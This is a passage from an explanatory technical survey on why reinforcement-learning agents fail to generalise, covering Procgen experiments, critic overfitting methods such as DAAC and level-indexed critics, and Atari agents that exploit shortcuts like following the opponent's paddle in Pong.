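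Keshari worked alone with little compute. Most of his results come from agents trained for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, and some of those agents were weak. In CoinRun they scored 5.7 on held-out levels, whereas the PPO agents in Bertoin and Rachelson's comparison scored 9.0. The Heist result at 25 million steps is more reliable because it comes from 12 runs. Keshari also notes that the held-out score in Cobbe and colleagues' Heist graph ends near 2, so the failure isn't limited to his agents.

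### Sampled and greedy actions

A trained policy gives each action a probability. A tester can draw actions at random with those probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways, and in Miner, another Procgen game, the choice completely changed the result.

| Miner, 8 million steps | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
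|---|---|---|---|
| sampled actions | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| greedy actions | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| random floor | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |

On held-out levels, the agents scored five times the floor with sampled actions but only about half the floor with greedy actions. The gap between training and held-out scores was still smaller with greedy actions, so comparing only the gaps would misleadingly suggest that the greedy agents generalised better.

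Greedy selection isn't always worse than sampling. In FruitBot, it scored 25.8 on held-out levels, against 22.9 for sampling. But when an agent has no clear preference, greedy selection always picks the action with the highest probability, even if the margin is tiny. If that action makes no progress, the agent may repeat it until time runs out, while a random agent would eventually get unstuck.

Keshari considered another explanation. Procgen has 15 actions, and in Miner three of them move left and three move right. If an agent's probability of moving left is split across three actions, a different action may come out as the most probable. He added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable, but the held-out score in Miner stayed below the floor, at 0.47. This makes repetition the more likely cause, though he didn't test it directly.

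The choice between the two is often unintentional. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects, 11 of which tested agents on held-out levels. All 11 sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the type that includes PPO), but in nine of them the test code did not specify which method to use.

### Hidden information

An agent that has mastered 200 levels can still do no better than chance on the next one. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that a limited set of training levels leaves the agent uncertain about what it faces on a new level, even when everything it needs is on the screen. If the agent can't interpret what it sees, it is in much the same position as if part of the level were hidden.

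Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. The map always shows the right enclosure, and with enough practice the robot reads all its training maps correctly. Training therefore favours the map. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, but it could not have learned that from training.

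The map is a semantic feature because it determines the right action in every zoo, so teaching the robot to ignore irrelevant details would not solve this problem. The same is true of a maze, where the agent can ignore the colour of the walls but not their position.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this idea into a formal model, the epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task with hidden information, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.) Take every environment M that is consistent with the training evidence D. At the start of each episode, the model draws one of them and doesn't reveal which. A policy π then has an average return of

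$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[\,J_M(\pi) \mid D\,\right]$$

where J_M is the return in environment M, and P gives the probability of each environment before training. If P is accurate, this average equals the expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the one that does best on average across everything those levels might turn out to be. It may do worse on the training levels than a policy that treats its knowledge as complete.

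They demonstrate the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right. A DQN agent learned to name the training pictures, but on a new picture it either guessed correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked through the remaining categories, had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

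To estimate roughly how large the difference can be, suppose the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures and the game stops after 100 guesses.

| After a wrong first guess, the agent | Average score in training | Average score on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| repeats the guess | 0 | −10 |
| guesses at random | 0 | −1 |
| tries the other categories in any order | 0 | −0.5 |

All three agents recognise clothes equally well. They differ only in what they do once they are wrong, and this difference has no effect in training because they are never wrong there.

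Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains an ensemble of policies to approximate the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. They report significant gains over standard methods in several Procgen games. They also suggest why adding random actions or other noise during training can help agents generalise, as it did in CoinRun. With noise, the agent can't rely on knowing exactly what comes next in a training level.

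### Too little exploration

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, place more emphasis on how the agent explores during training. Once an agent has found a good route through a level, it has little reason to go anywhere else. Exploring more widely may not improve its training score, but can teach it things it will need on other levels. They support this with experiments in small environments where the agent can store what it learns in a table, so the results don't depend on how a neural network processes images.

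Their method, EDE, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the range of possible returns from each action. It uses the ensemble to find states the agent knows too little about, and encourages the agent to visit them. According to Jiang and colleagues, EDE was the first method based on predicting returns, as DQN is, to match the best results on both Procgen and Crafter, another benchmark for generalisation. However, Keshari found in an audit that EDE's released code also takes a random action 5% of the time during testing, which could help an agent escape from a dead end regardless of what it learned in training.

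This explanation fits the maze agent that got stuck when it started in an unfamiliar corner, since it had learned little beyond its usual routes. But when Zhang and colleagues started agents at random points in the mazes during training, scores on unseen mazes improved only a little. Seeing more of each training maze was evidently not enough, although random starts are a cruder way to explore than EDE.

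Lack of exploration can't explain the guessing game. Every picture has the same ten possible answers, and an agent that had tried all ten on every training picture would still be unsure about a new one, so it needs a way to respond to a failed guess.

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained to explore, instead of to win, also explored well on unseen levels. They tentatively suggest that the best way to explore a maze doesn't depend on where the prize is, so an exploring agent has less to memorise. Their method, ExpGen, therefore explores during the test itself. It trains an ensemble of agents to win and a separate agent to explore. If the ensemble agrees on an action, ExpGen takes it. If not, it takes an exploratory step, which may lead to a place where the ensemble agrees again. They report good results across the Procgen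 games.

ExpGen fits the hidden-information account at least as well as it fits Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis, because it explores when the ensemble is uncertain about the current level. Keshari's results for Heist agents trained for 8 million steps also fit the hidden-information account. With greedy actions, these agents completed about 5% of held-out levels, far fewer than random play, so moving at random worked better than committing to a bad guess.

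The two accounts predict different results in a maze with no irrelevant scenery. If the main problem is narrow experience, an agent that has explored its training mazes thoroughly should do well on new ones even with greedy actions. If the main problem is uncertainty, that agent should still get stuck, and letting it change course after a failure should help. Zhang and colleagues' mazes would suit this experiment, ideally with the same training mazes and network for every agent.

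How much an agent should explore during a test also depends on the game. Ghosh and colleagues point out that only one episode counts, so a thorough search may lose more reward than it gains. In a maze, a wrong turn mostly wastes time, but elsewhere it can end the episode. Zisselman and colleagues suggest estimating how much better or worse each action is likely to be, and exploring more cautiously where a mistake would do more harm. They leave Dodgeball, another Procgen game, as an open problem, and don't know whether it needs a better combination of exploration and methods for ignoring irrelevant details, or a completely different approach.

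## Ninja: predicting the score from the background colour

The explanations for Heist concern how an agent chooses its actions on a new level. The generalisation gap may also come from the critic, which predicts future return. Many agents use one network for both the policy and the critic, so the policy can use whatever the critic learns about the training levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing causes overfitting. They illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always somewhere to the right.

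### The same action but different values

The opening screens of the two levels mean the same thing. The agent, the bombs and the platform are in the same places, and the right move is to go right. Only the colours and patterns differ, with a black background in one level and a blue one in the other. A trained PPO agent completes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, nothing else scores, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the values of the two opening screens are

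$$V_{\text{black}} = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

The rest of each level is off screen, so the positions of the visible objects don't indicate how long the level is. The critic has to recognise the level to predict both values correctly, and it can do so from the background alone. The policy doesn't need to recognise the level, a difference that Raileanu and Fergus call the policy-value representation asymmetry.

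In a shared network, the image-processing layers reduce the screen to a list of features. Two small output layers, called heads, both use this list. The policy head produces action probabilities, and the value head predicts the value. Suppose one feature comes to signal a black background because this reduces the value head's error. If jumping early happened to work on several black training levels, the policy head can learn to jump early whenever that feature is active. The agent then jumps early on an unseen black level, whether or not it helps there.

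These two levels differ little in value, however, and a critic that predicted 9.64 for both would be wrong by only about 0.13. Recognising levels probably reduces the critic's error more when they differ in difficulty. PPO averaged 7.3 points on Ninja's training levels, so it failed about a quarter of the time. If an agent always completes one level but completes another only half the time, their values differ by about 5 points. The argument about shared features also applies here.

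### Evidence that the critic memorises

Raileanu and Fergus tracked the value that two agents predicted through a single Ninja level. The prediction of the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line towards the goal, as the true value does, while that of the agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Both agents saw the same kind of screen, so the first agent's accuracy probably came from recognising the level and its own progress through it.

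They also compared predictions for the opening screens of 200 levels that all the agents had trained on. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, the predictions generally varied less between levels when the agent had trained on more levels, as one would expect if the critic could no longer memorise the outcome of each level.

Showing that the critic's memorisation harms the policy is harder. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and in most games both the critic's error and the score on unseen levels rose with the number of levels. They take this as support for their claim, since a less accurate critic would usually go with a worse agent. But extra levels make values harder to memorise and teach the policy more about the game, so the two measures could rise together even if the critic had no effect on the policy's features.

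Raileanu and Fergus ran a more direct test by changing only the background. They took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each with different backgrounds, and measured how much the agents' features and action probabilities changed. The features of their own agents changed less than those of PPO agents trained on the same number of levels, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods.

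They consider the policy result inconclusive because some Procgen actions are interchangeable. Two of Ninja's actions move the agent right, so a shift from one to the other looks like a change of policy but doesn't affect play. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions, as Keshari did in Miner, would remove this problem.

### Separate networks, advantages and an adversary

Raileanu and Fergus's remedy, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), trains separate networks for the policy and the value. According to them, earlier experiments had shown that separation alone made agents much worse, even on their training levels. The policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, so a network that processes images benefits from a second prediction task. DAAC therefore has the policy network also predict the advantage, rather than the value.

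The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. In Ninja, standing still for one step delays the goal by one step and loses a thousandth of the value. The advantage of standing still is therefore about −0.0098 on the black level and −0.0095 on the blue one. The values differ by 0.25 but the advantages by only 0.0003, so distinguishing the two levels would barely improve a network's advantage predictions.

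The value network has parameters φ and learns from the returns the agent actually received:

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(\hat V_t - V_\phi(s_t))^2\big]$$

DAAC uses its predictions to estimate how much better each step turned out than expected, and a weighted sum of these differences gives the advantage:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

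The constant λ, here 0.95, reduces the weight of later steps. The policy network, with parameters θ, has one head for the actions and another that predicts this advantage. It maximises

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta) = J_\pi(\theta) + \alpha_s S_\pi(\theta) - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\hat A_t - A_\theta(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

Here J_π is the usual PPO objective and S_π is the entropy bonus. The last term penalises errors in the predicted advantage, with a weight of 0.25 on Procgen. The value loss updates only the value network, but errors in that network's predictions still affect the policy through the advantages.

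The full method, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), adds an adversary. This is a small network, D, that receives the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first screen came earlier. If screen i came before screen j, its loss should be

$$L_D = -\log D(f_i, f_j) - \log\left[1 - D(f_j, f_i)\right]$$

where f is the list of features for a screen. (The published formula has the pair in the same order in both terms. An adversary trained that way would do best by always answering one half, so the second pair is presumably meant to be reversed.) Training then adjusts the policy network to make the adversary as uncertain as possible:

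$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D(f_i, f_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[1 - D(f_i, f_j)\right]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D is one half, and rises to 1.20 when the adversary is 90% sure of the order. IDAAC multiplies the loss by a small weight, 0.001 on Procgen, and subtracts the result from the DAAC objective. Raileanu and Fergus reason that features with no information about the order can't reveal how many steps remain.

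In the example with two colours, though, the adversary provides no pressure to remove a background that stays black throughout a level, because the background identifies the level but not which of two screens came first. Raileanu and Fergus note that backgrounds also vary a little within a level, and the adversary can act on that variation. The adversary could also remove useful information. In Heist, a screen on which the agent holds a key must come after one on which it doesn't, so the adversary could remove the information about whether the agent has the key, which the agent needs.

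### Results on Procgen and control tasks

The table compares the methods on Procgen after 25 million training steps on 200 levels. Scores for all games are percentages of PPO's score. UCB-DrAC is the version of DrAC that selects its picture alterations automatically. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) also separates the two networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values.

| Method | All games, training | All games, held-out | Ninja, training | Ninja, held-out |
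|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

DAAC scores lower than PPG in training but higher on held-out levels, which suggests that it memorises less. The adversary adds only 1.4 points to DAAC's average, much less than the variation of about 6 points between runs.

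The improvement is uneven across games. IDAAC's held-out score is more than four times PPO's in BigFish and Plunder, while the median game improves by about 36%. In Plunder the training score also rose, from 6.1 to 24.6, so the agent mostly learned to play better. In Heist, IDAAC cut the gap between training and held-out scores from 4.6 points to 1.0, but the held-out score rose only from 2.5 to 3.5, which is about what an agent that can't see the screen scores.

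In Ninja, the gap between IDAAC's scores on training levels and unseen levels is 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 for PPO. IDAAC improved on PPO's score on unseen levels, but improved more on the training levels. Keeping value prediction out of the policy network evidently didn't stop the agent from learning things that work only on the training levels.

To check which parts of DAAC were needed, Raileanu and Fergus tried two variants. One kept the separate value network but made the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both. Both variants did worse than DAAC on training and test levels in most games. This supports the claim that value prediction harms the policy's features, but neither variant shows whether advantage prediction helps. Testing that would require separate networks with no extra prediction task.

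Garcin and colleagues later ran that comparison. Separate networks alone improved PPO's scores on both training and test levels, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. Their agents made one pass over each batch of experience for the policy and nine for the value function, as DAAC does. These settings may explain why separation worked here after failing in the earlier experiments, and may also account for part of DAAC's success.

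Raileanu and Fergus also tested their methods, DAAC and IDAAC, on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, and catching a ball in a cup. A video of natural footage or a synthetic pattern played in the background, and the test videos were ones the agents had not seen in training. Both methods earned higher returns on the test videos than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC.

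Differences in level length explain these results less well. Raileanu and Fergus expect their method to help most when the agent sees only part of a level, has a goal to reach, and faces levels of different lengths. Balancing a pole on a cart doesn't fit this description. The videos could still have correlated with high or low returns by chance during training, and a shared network could have learned those correlations through the critic.

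### Measuring level identity inside a network

We can't tell from a network's scores whether its features identify the level, but one way to test this is to train a classifier to predict the current level from those features. In *DRED* (2024), Garcin, Doran and others found that such a classifier identified the correct level out of 200 in 49% of cases when the agent had visited its training levels equally often. Random guessing would be correct in 0.5% of cases.

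A more general measure is mutual information, which doesn't depend on the skill of a particular classifier:

$$I(Z;L) = \sum_{z,\,l} p(z,l)\,\log\frac{p(z,l)}{p(z)\,p(l)}$$

Here Z denotes the features and L the level's identity. The information is zero if the features have the same distribution on every level. It is highest when the features always identify the level, and for 200 equally common levels that maximum is log 200, or about 5.3 nats. If a classifier can identify the level from the features 49% of the time, the information is at least 1.9 nats by Fano's inequality.

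Garcin and colleagues estimated how much information each trained agent's features contain about level identity, using 4,096 screens per agent, or about 20 per level. Their estimator measures the distances between the screens' lists of features. The more of a screen's nearest neighbours come from the same level as the screen, the higher the estimate.

When PPO used separate networks for the actor and critic, the actor's features carried 20% less information about the level than the shared network's did, and the critic's carried 35% more. The table shows the percentage of the level information available in the screens that each network extracted. DCPG is a variant of PPG that trains the critic on delayed targets.

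| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2 | 52.3 | 88.4 |
| PPG | 70.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| DCPG | 77.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |

The PPO result fits the asymmetry well. When the critic has its own network, it gets better at telling levels apart, while the actor gets worse. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement in scores, because the separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. The separate actor still extracts more than half of the available information about the level.

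The results for the other two algorithms are less simple. In PPG, separation increased the level information in the actor, yet PPG scores higher than PPO. The increase probably occurs because PPG trains its actor to predict values, which fits the asymmetry. Garcin and colleagues think this training also helps because PPG does it on very large and varied batches of experience, from which the actor can learn what predicts the value on every level, such as how close a coin is, rather than the length of one particular level.

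After PPO's actor and critic were separated, the actor's features carried 37% more information about the value than the shared network's, even though the actor wasn't trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic's predictions determine the advantages, which influence where the agent goes, and the agent ended up on screens that revealed more about the value. The actor extracted roughly 90% of this information, about the same share as the shared network.

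### A bound on the gap

Garcin and colleagues link level information to the generalisation gap with the formula

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}$$

where Z is now the actor's features, |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. For a game scored from 0 to 10 with 200 training levels, this simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^2}{200}\; I(Z;L)} = \sqrt{I(Z;L)}$$

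With 1.9 nats of information, the gap could be at most 1.4 points. Cutting the information by 20% would lower this limit by about 11%, to 1.2 points. Even features that identified the level perfectly, with 5.3 nats, would allow a gap of at most 2.3 points.

Real gaps are larger than that. Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO's gap was 4.6 points in Heist and 3.6 in Maze, both scored from 0 to 10. The bound therefore can't hold for the information that Garcin and colleagues measured.

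The problem seems to lie in a step of the proof. It starts from the limit derived by Bertran and colleagues, which depends on how much the finished policy reveals about the whole training set. That can amount to hundreds of nats. The proof then replaces this quantity with the information in the actor's features, but the estimator only measures how much the features reveal about which of the 200 levels is on screen, which can never exceed 5.3 nats.

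A variation on their assembly line shows that the two quantities can differ completely. Suppose half the parts on every level are defective, and a network has memorised the right answer for each training screen from its background. If its final features record only "accept" or "reject", every level produces the same mix of the two, so the features carry no information about which level it is. The formula then gives a gap of zero, even though the network has no memorised answers for a new level and can only guess. Level information is still useful for comparing similar agents, but a low value doesn't guarantee that an agent will generalise.

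### Choosing which levels to practise

Agents usually train on each level equally often. Adaptive level sampling adjusts how often each level appears during training. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), for example, favours levels from which the agent still seems to have a lot to learn.

In *DRED*, Garcin and others examined how the choice of training levels affects memorisation in agents with a shared network. When training favoured levels on which the critic's predictions were poor, the classifier's accuracy fell from 49% to 23%. This may be because the critic's error is small on levels it has memorised, so those levels come up less often and the network has fewer chances to learn to identify them.

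PLR averaged 128% of PPO's held-out score in the comparison by Raileanu and Fergus, well below IDAAC's 164%. But in Ninja it had the highest held-out score of any method, 7.2 against IDAAC's 6.8, though the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. PLR needs no change to the network, so one could combine it with a separate critic.

### Giving the critic the level index

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tell the critic which training level the agent is on, which is nearly the opposite of hiding the level. The actor never receives this information, and the critic isn't needed after training, so the agent can still play new levels.

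Their argument starts from what happens when the critic can't tell levels apart. Let V_z(s) be the value of screen s on level z. A critic that sees only the screen learns the average over levels:

$$\bar V(s) = \sum_z q_z(s)\, V_z(s)$$

where q_z(s) is the probability of being on level z when that screen appears. Compared with an advantage based on the level's own value, the advantage is then wrong by a fixed amount on each level:

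$$A_{\text{shared}} = A_{\text{own}} + \left(V_z(s) - \bar V(s)\right)$$

The correction is positive on easy levels, making even poor actions look good, and negative on hard levels, where even the best action can look bad.

One of the paper's examples has an easy and a hard level that share a single screen. The right action earns 1 and the wrong action 0.9 on the easy level, compared with 0.2 and 0 on the hard one. If the agent picks each action half the time, the easy level has a value of 0.95 and the hard level 0.1, which average 0.525.

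| Level | Action | Reward | Advantage, level's own value | Advantage, shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | right | 1.0 | +0.05 | +0.475 |
| easy | wrong | 0.9 | −0.05 | +0.375 |
| hard | right | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.325 |
| hard | wrong | 0.0 | −0.10 | −0.525 |

With the shared value, training encourages the wrong action whenever the agent tries it on the easy level, and discourages the right action on the hard level. Averaged over both levels, the right action still gets +0.075 and the wrong one −0.075, as with the separate values. The shared value therefore doesn't change the average direction of learning, but individual updates often favour the wrong action. Since each update affects which actions the agent tries next, a few wrong updates can slow training.

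Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for simple one-step problems in which the same action is best on every level. Agents with either kind of critic eventually settle on the best action. If the critic uses each level's own value, every update after some point improves the agent. If it uses the shared value, and the best action earns different rewards on different levels, some updates keep making the agent slightly worse for as long as it trains. The proof doesn't apply directly to PPO, which averages over many samples before each update, so some of these errors cancel.

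They tested the idea in CartPole with two levels that differed only in gravity, which the agent couldn't observe. Giving the critic the level index raised the average return and made it more consistent between runs. When both levels had the same gravity, the index made no difference. A critic with the extra output heads but no useful index did no better than the shared critic, so the improvement didn't come from the extra parameters.

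### Better scores, but often the same gap

On Procgen, Liu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels per game and tested them on 600 unseen ones. Actor and critic shared an image-processing network, but the best version of the critic had a separate value head for each training level:

$$V(s,z) = w_z^\top \phi(s) + b_z$$

Here φ(s) is the shared list of features, and w_z and b_z are weights that apply only to level z. Averaged over the 16 games, giving each level its own weights raised the return on unseen levels by 40.8% compared with an ordinary critic. A version that used the level index to rescale and shift the features before a single value head gained 21.2%.

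On the training levels, the separate heads raised the return by 24.2%, so much of the benefit seems to be better learning in general. Their results for single games support this:

| Game | Ordinary critic: training | unseen | gap | Separate heads: training | unseen | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 5.71 | 3.39 | 2.32 | 6.73 | 4.39 | 2.34 |
| CoinRun | 6.83 | 5.76 | 1.07 | 7.86 | 6.80 | 1.06 |
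| BossFight | 5.11 | 4.44 | 0.67 | 10.13 | 8.97 | 1.16 |
| StarPilot | 14.44 | 7.96 | 6.48 | 17.77 | 13.10 | 4.67 |
| Heist | 4.14 | 0.24 | 3.90 | 4.12 | 0.20 | 3.92 |

In Ninja and CoinRun, both scores rose by about a point and the gap stayed the same. Across all 16 games, the gap widened in ten and narrowed in six, though some of these changes are tiny.

The size of the gain may also depend on how Liu and colleagues tested the agents, which always took the most probable action. In Keshari's experiments, agents tested this way sometimes got stuck and scored below random play. A return of 0.24 in Heist suggests the same problem, since random play earned about 3 points on Keshari's easier levels. Part of the 40.8% could therefore come from agents getting stuck less often, and a test with sampled actions would show how much. Half of the levels came from Procgen's hard setting, so these scores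 aren't comparable with IDAAC's.

### An accurate critic: harmful or helpful?

Raileanu and Fergus agree with Liu and colleagues that the value depends on the level even where the right action doesn't. But Raileanu and Fergus argue that an ordinary agent's critic predicts values on the training levels too well, and that the features it needs for this mislead the policy. Liu and colleagues argue instead that the critic's predictions for each level are too poor, and that these errors disrupt the policy's training.

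The two explanations predict different things about the critic's error. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments with PPO, agents with less accurate critics did better on unseen levels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, critics with the index had a lower final error than ordinary critics in 11 of the 16 games, and the agents usually did better on unseen levels. This doesn't refute the overfitting account, because DAAC also combines accurate values with good generalisation. Accurate values may harm generalisation only when the critic has to learn them from features it shares with the policy.

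The index might work partly by preventing overfitting. An ordinary critic can learn how long or difficult a Ninja level is only by recognising the level on the screen from features such as the background colour. With a separate head for each level, the weights b_z can store that information, so the shared features don't have to identify the level. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the level information in their shared network, so it isn't known whether this happens.

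Their experiment with BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, provides better evidence for their explanation. The robot trained on 100 fixed terrains, and the actor and critic had separate networks from the start, so the critic's features could not leak into the policy. The index still raised the average return on 100 unseen terrains from 90.7 to 190.4 with separate heads. An ordinary critic with about five times as many parameters didn't produce a similar improvement.

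When Liu and colleagues gave the index to the robot's actor as well, returns collapsed on both the unseen terrains and the training terrains. The actor may have had too little experience of each terrain to learn from the index. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the result, because an actor that had memorised the training terrains should have done well on them.

Neither group trained agents on Procgen with both a separate critic and the level index. Comparing agents with neither change, each change alone, and both would help show how much each explanation contributes. If the index mainly works by keeping level-specific features out of a shared network, it should add little once the critic has its own network. If it mainly works by correcting the advantages, it should help about as much whether or not the critic is separate.

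## Atari: small changes to a game the agent has mastered

The Ninja agents trained on 200 levels, which gave them some evidence that the background colour doesn't determine the right move. An agent that learns an Atari game usually trains on a single level, with the same graphics and rules in every episode, so nothing in its training distinguishes the game's rules from its appearance. Atari games also have no generator to supply held-out levels, so researchers test these agents by altering the game.

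An early example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 points on the original game. The agent never scored more than 3 on four kinds of variant, though they kept the game's dynamics and would hardly trouble a person. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the variant from the old weights, also failed.

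As in the CoinRun test with new backgrounds, these scores show how large the drop can be but not what the agent had relied on.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

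The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. At a correlation of 0.99, an estimate of the ball's height based on the paddle's would typically be off by about 14% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. The agent's own paddle is tall enough to hit the ball despite much of that error. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

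They noticed this because they had built SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can inspect. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on screen and their positions, calculates relations such as distances and speeds, and uses those to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert its small network into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

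They then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents, which had scored 17.2 and 16.4 on the normal game, fell to about −21, the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

An invisible opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, so this test alone can't show that the pixel agents were following the paddle. A second version, with a "lazy" opponent, leaves every object on the screen. The opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again once the agent has hit it, so its paddle is a poor guide exactly when the agent needs one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six pixel-based agents on this version:

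| Agent | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| random play | −21 | −21 |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are refinements of DQN. Here, IMPALA is a training algorithm, from the same work as the IMPALA network in earlier sections.

Performance collapses for five of the six agents, as expected if they followed the opponent's paddle. IMPALA hardly changes, so the shortcut isn't inevitable. The evidence for the pixel agents is still indirect, because in normal Pong the ball rarely approaches while the opponent stands elsewhere. A more conclusive test would be to put the opponent's paddle at the wrong height and see whether the agent's paddle goes there too.

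This correlation is part of the game's program, so it holds however the agent behaves, unlike the link between Sonic's timer and his position. More varied play during training would not have broken it.

### Thirty-two altered games

Pong was one of 17 games in the study by Blüml and colleagues, who tested agents on 32 altered versions. They made these with *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit that overwrites values in the console's memory during play, because the games' source code isn't public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

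The pixel agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. Each then played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds, without further training. These seeds determine the chance events in a run, not a level. The scores are interquartile means, or averages of the middle half of the results. The tests used sticky actions at the usual 25%, so blind replay can't explain the high scores on the original games.

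Overall, every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the pixel agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues examined most closely.

### New colours

Only five of the 32 versions change nothing but the colours. These versions isolate the effect of the game's appearance, because the right action at every moment stays the same.

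| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 1 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 0 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 1,476 |

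In Breakout, a PPO agent handles red bricks but not a red paddle and ball. It can therefore play with an unfamiliar image, at least when the change doesn't affect the objects it has to track.

The agents may also have had trouble seeing the recoloured objects. The PPO agents receive greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, so they see a new colour only as a change in brightness. A small, darker ball could be hard to distinguish from the black background, whatever the agent has learned. Training new agents on the recoloured game can test this. In the first HackAtari study, PPO agents trained on normal Freeway scored 31.4 on the normal game and 24.6 when all the cars were the same colour, while agents trained with single-coloured cars scored 32.7. Poor visibility therefore doesn't explain the drop in Freeway, but it remains a possible explanation in Breakout.

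In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all three agents score less than half as much as random play. This may be partly because DQN almost always takes the action it rates highest and so can get stuck repeating a useless one, as Keshari's agents probably did in Miner.

### New rules

Most of the other versions change how the game behaves, so a lower score has more possible explanations. HackAtari makes the smallest such change in Space Invaders, where it moves the player's protective shields slightly to the right. Moving them one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. PPO scored 1,406 on the original, 1,533 after the one-pixel shift and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift. Moving the shields also moves the positions that are safe from enemy shots, but one pixel can hardly matter to good play, so DQN seems to have depended on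 exact positions.

Another version stops all the cars in Freeway, which should make crossing easy. IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35, but PPO's fell from 31 to 8 and the other four agents scored about zero. An agent that has learned to wait for nearby cars to pass may wait forever if they never move. Waiting works when every car moves, and it doesn't depend on recognising a background. When the cars stopped at the edge instead, PPO, C51 and MDQN did better than on the original game. But IMPALA fell to 11, so waiting can't be the whole explanation.

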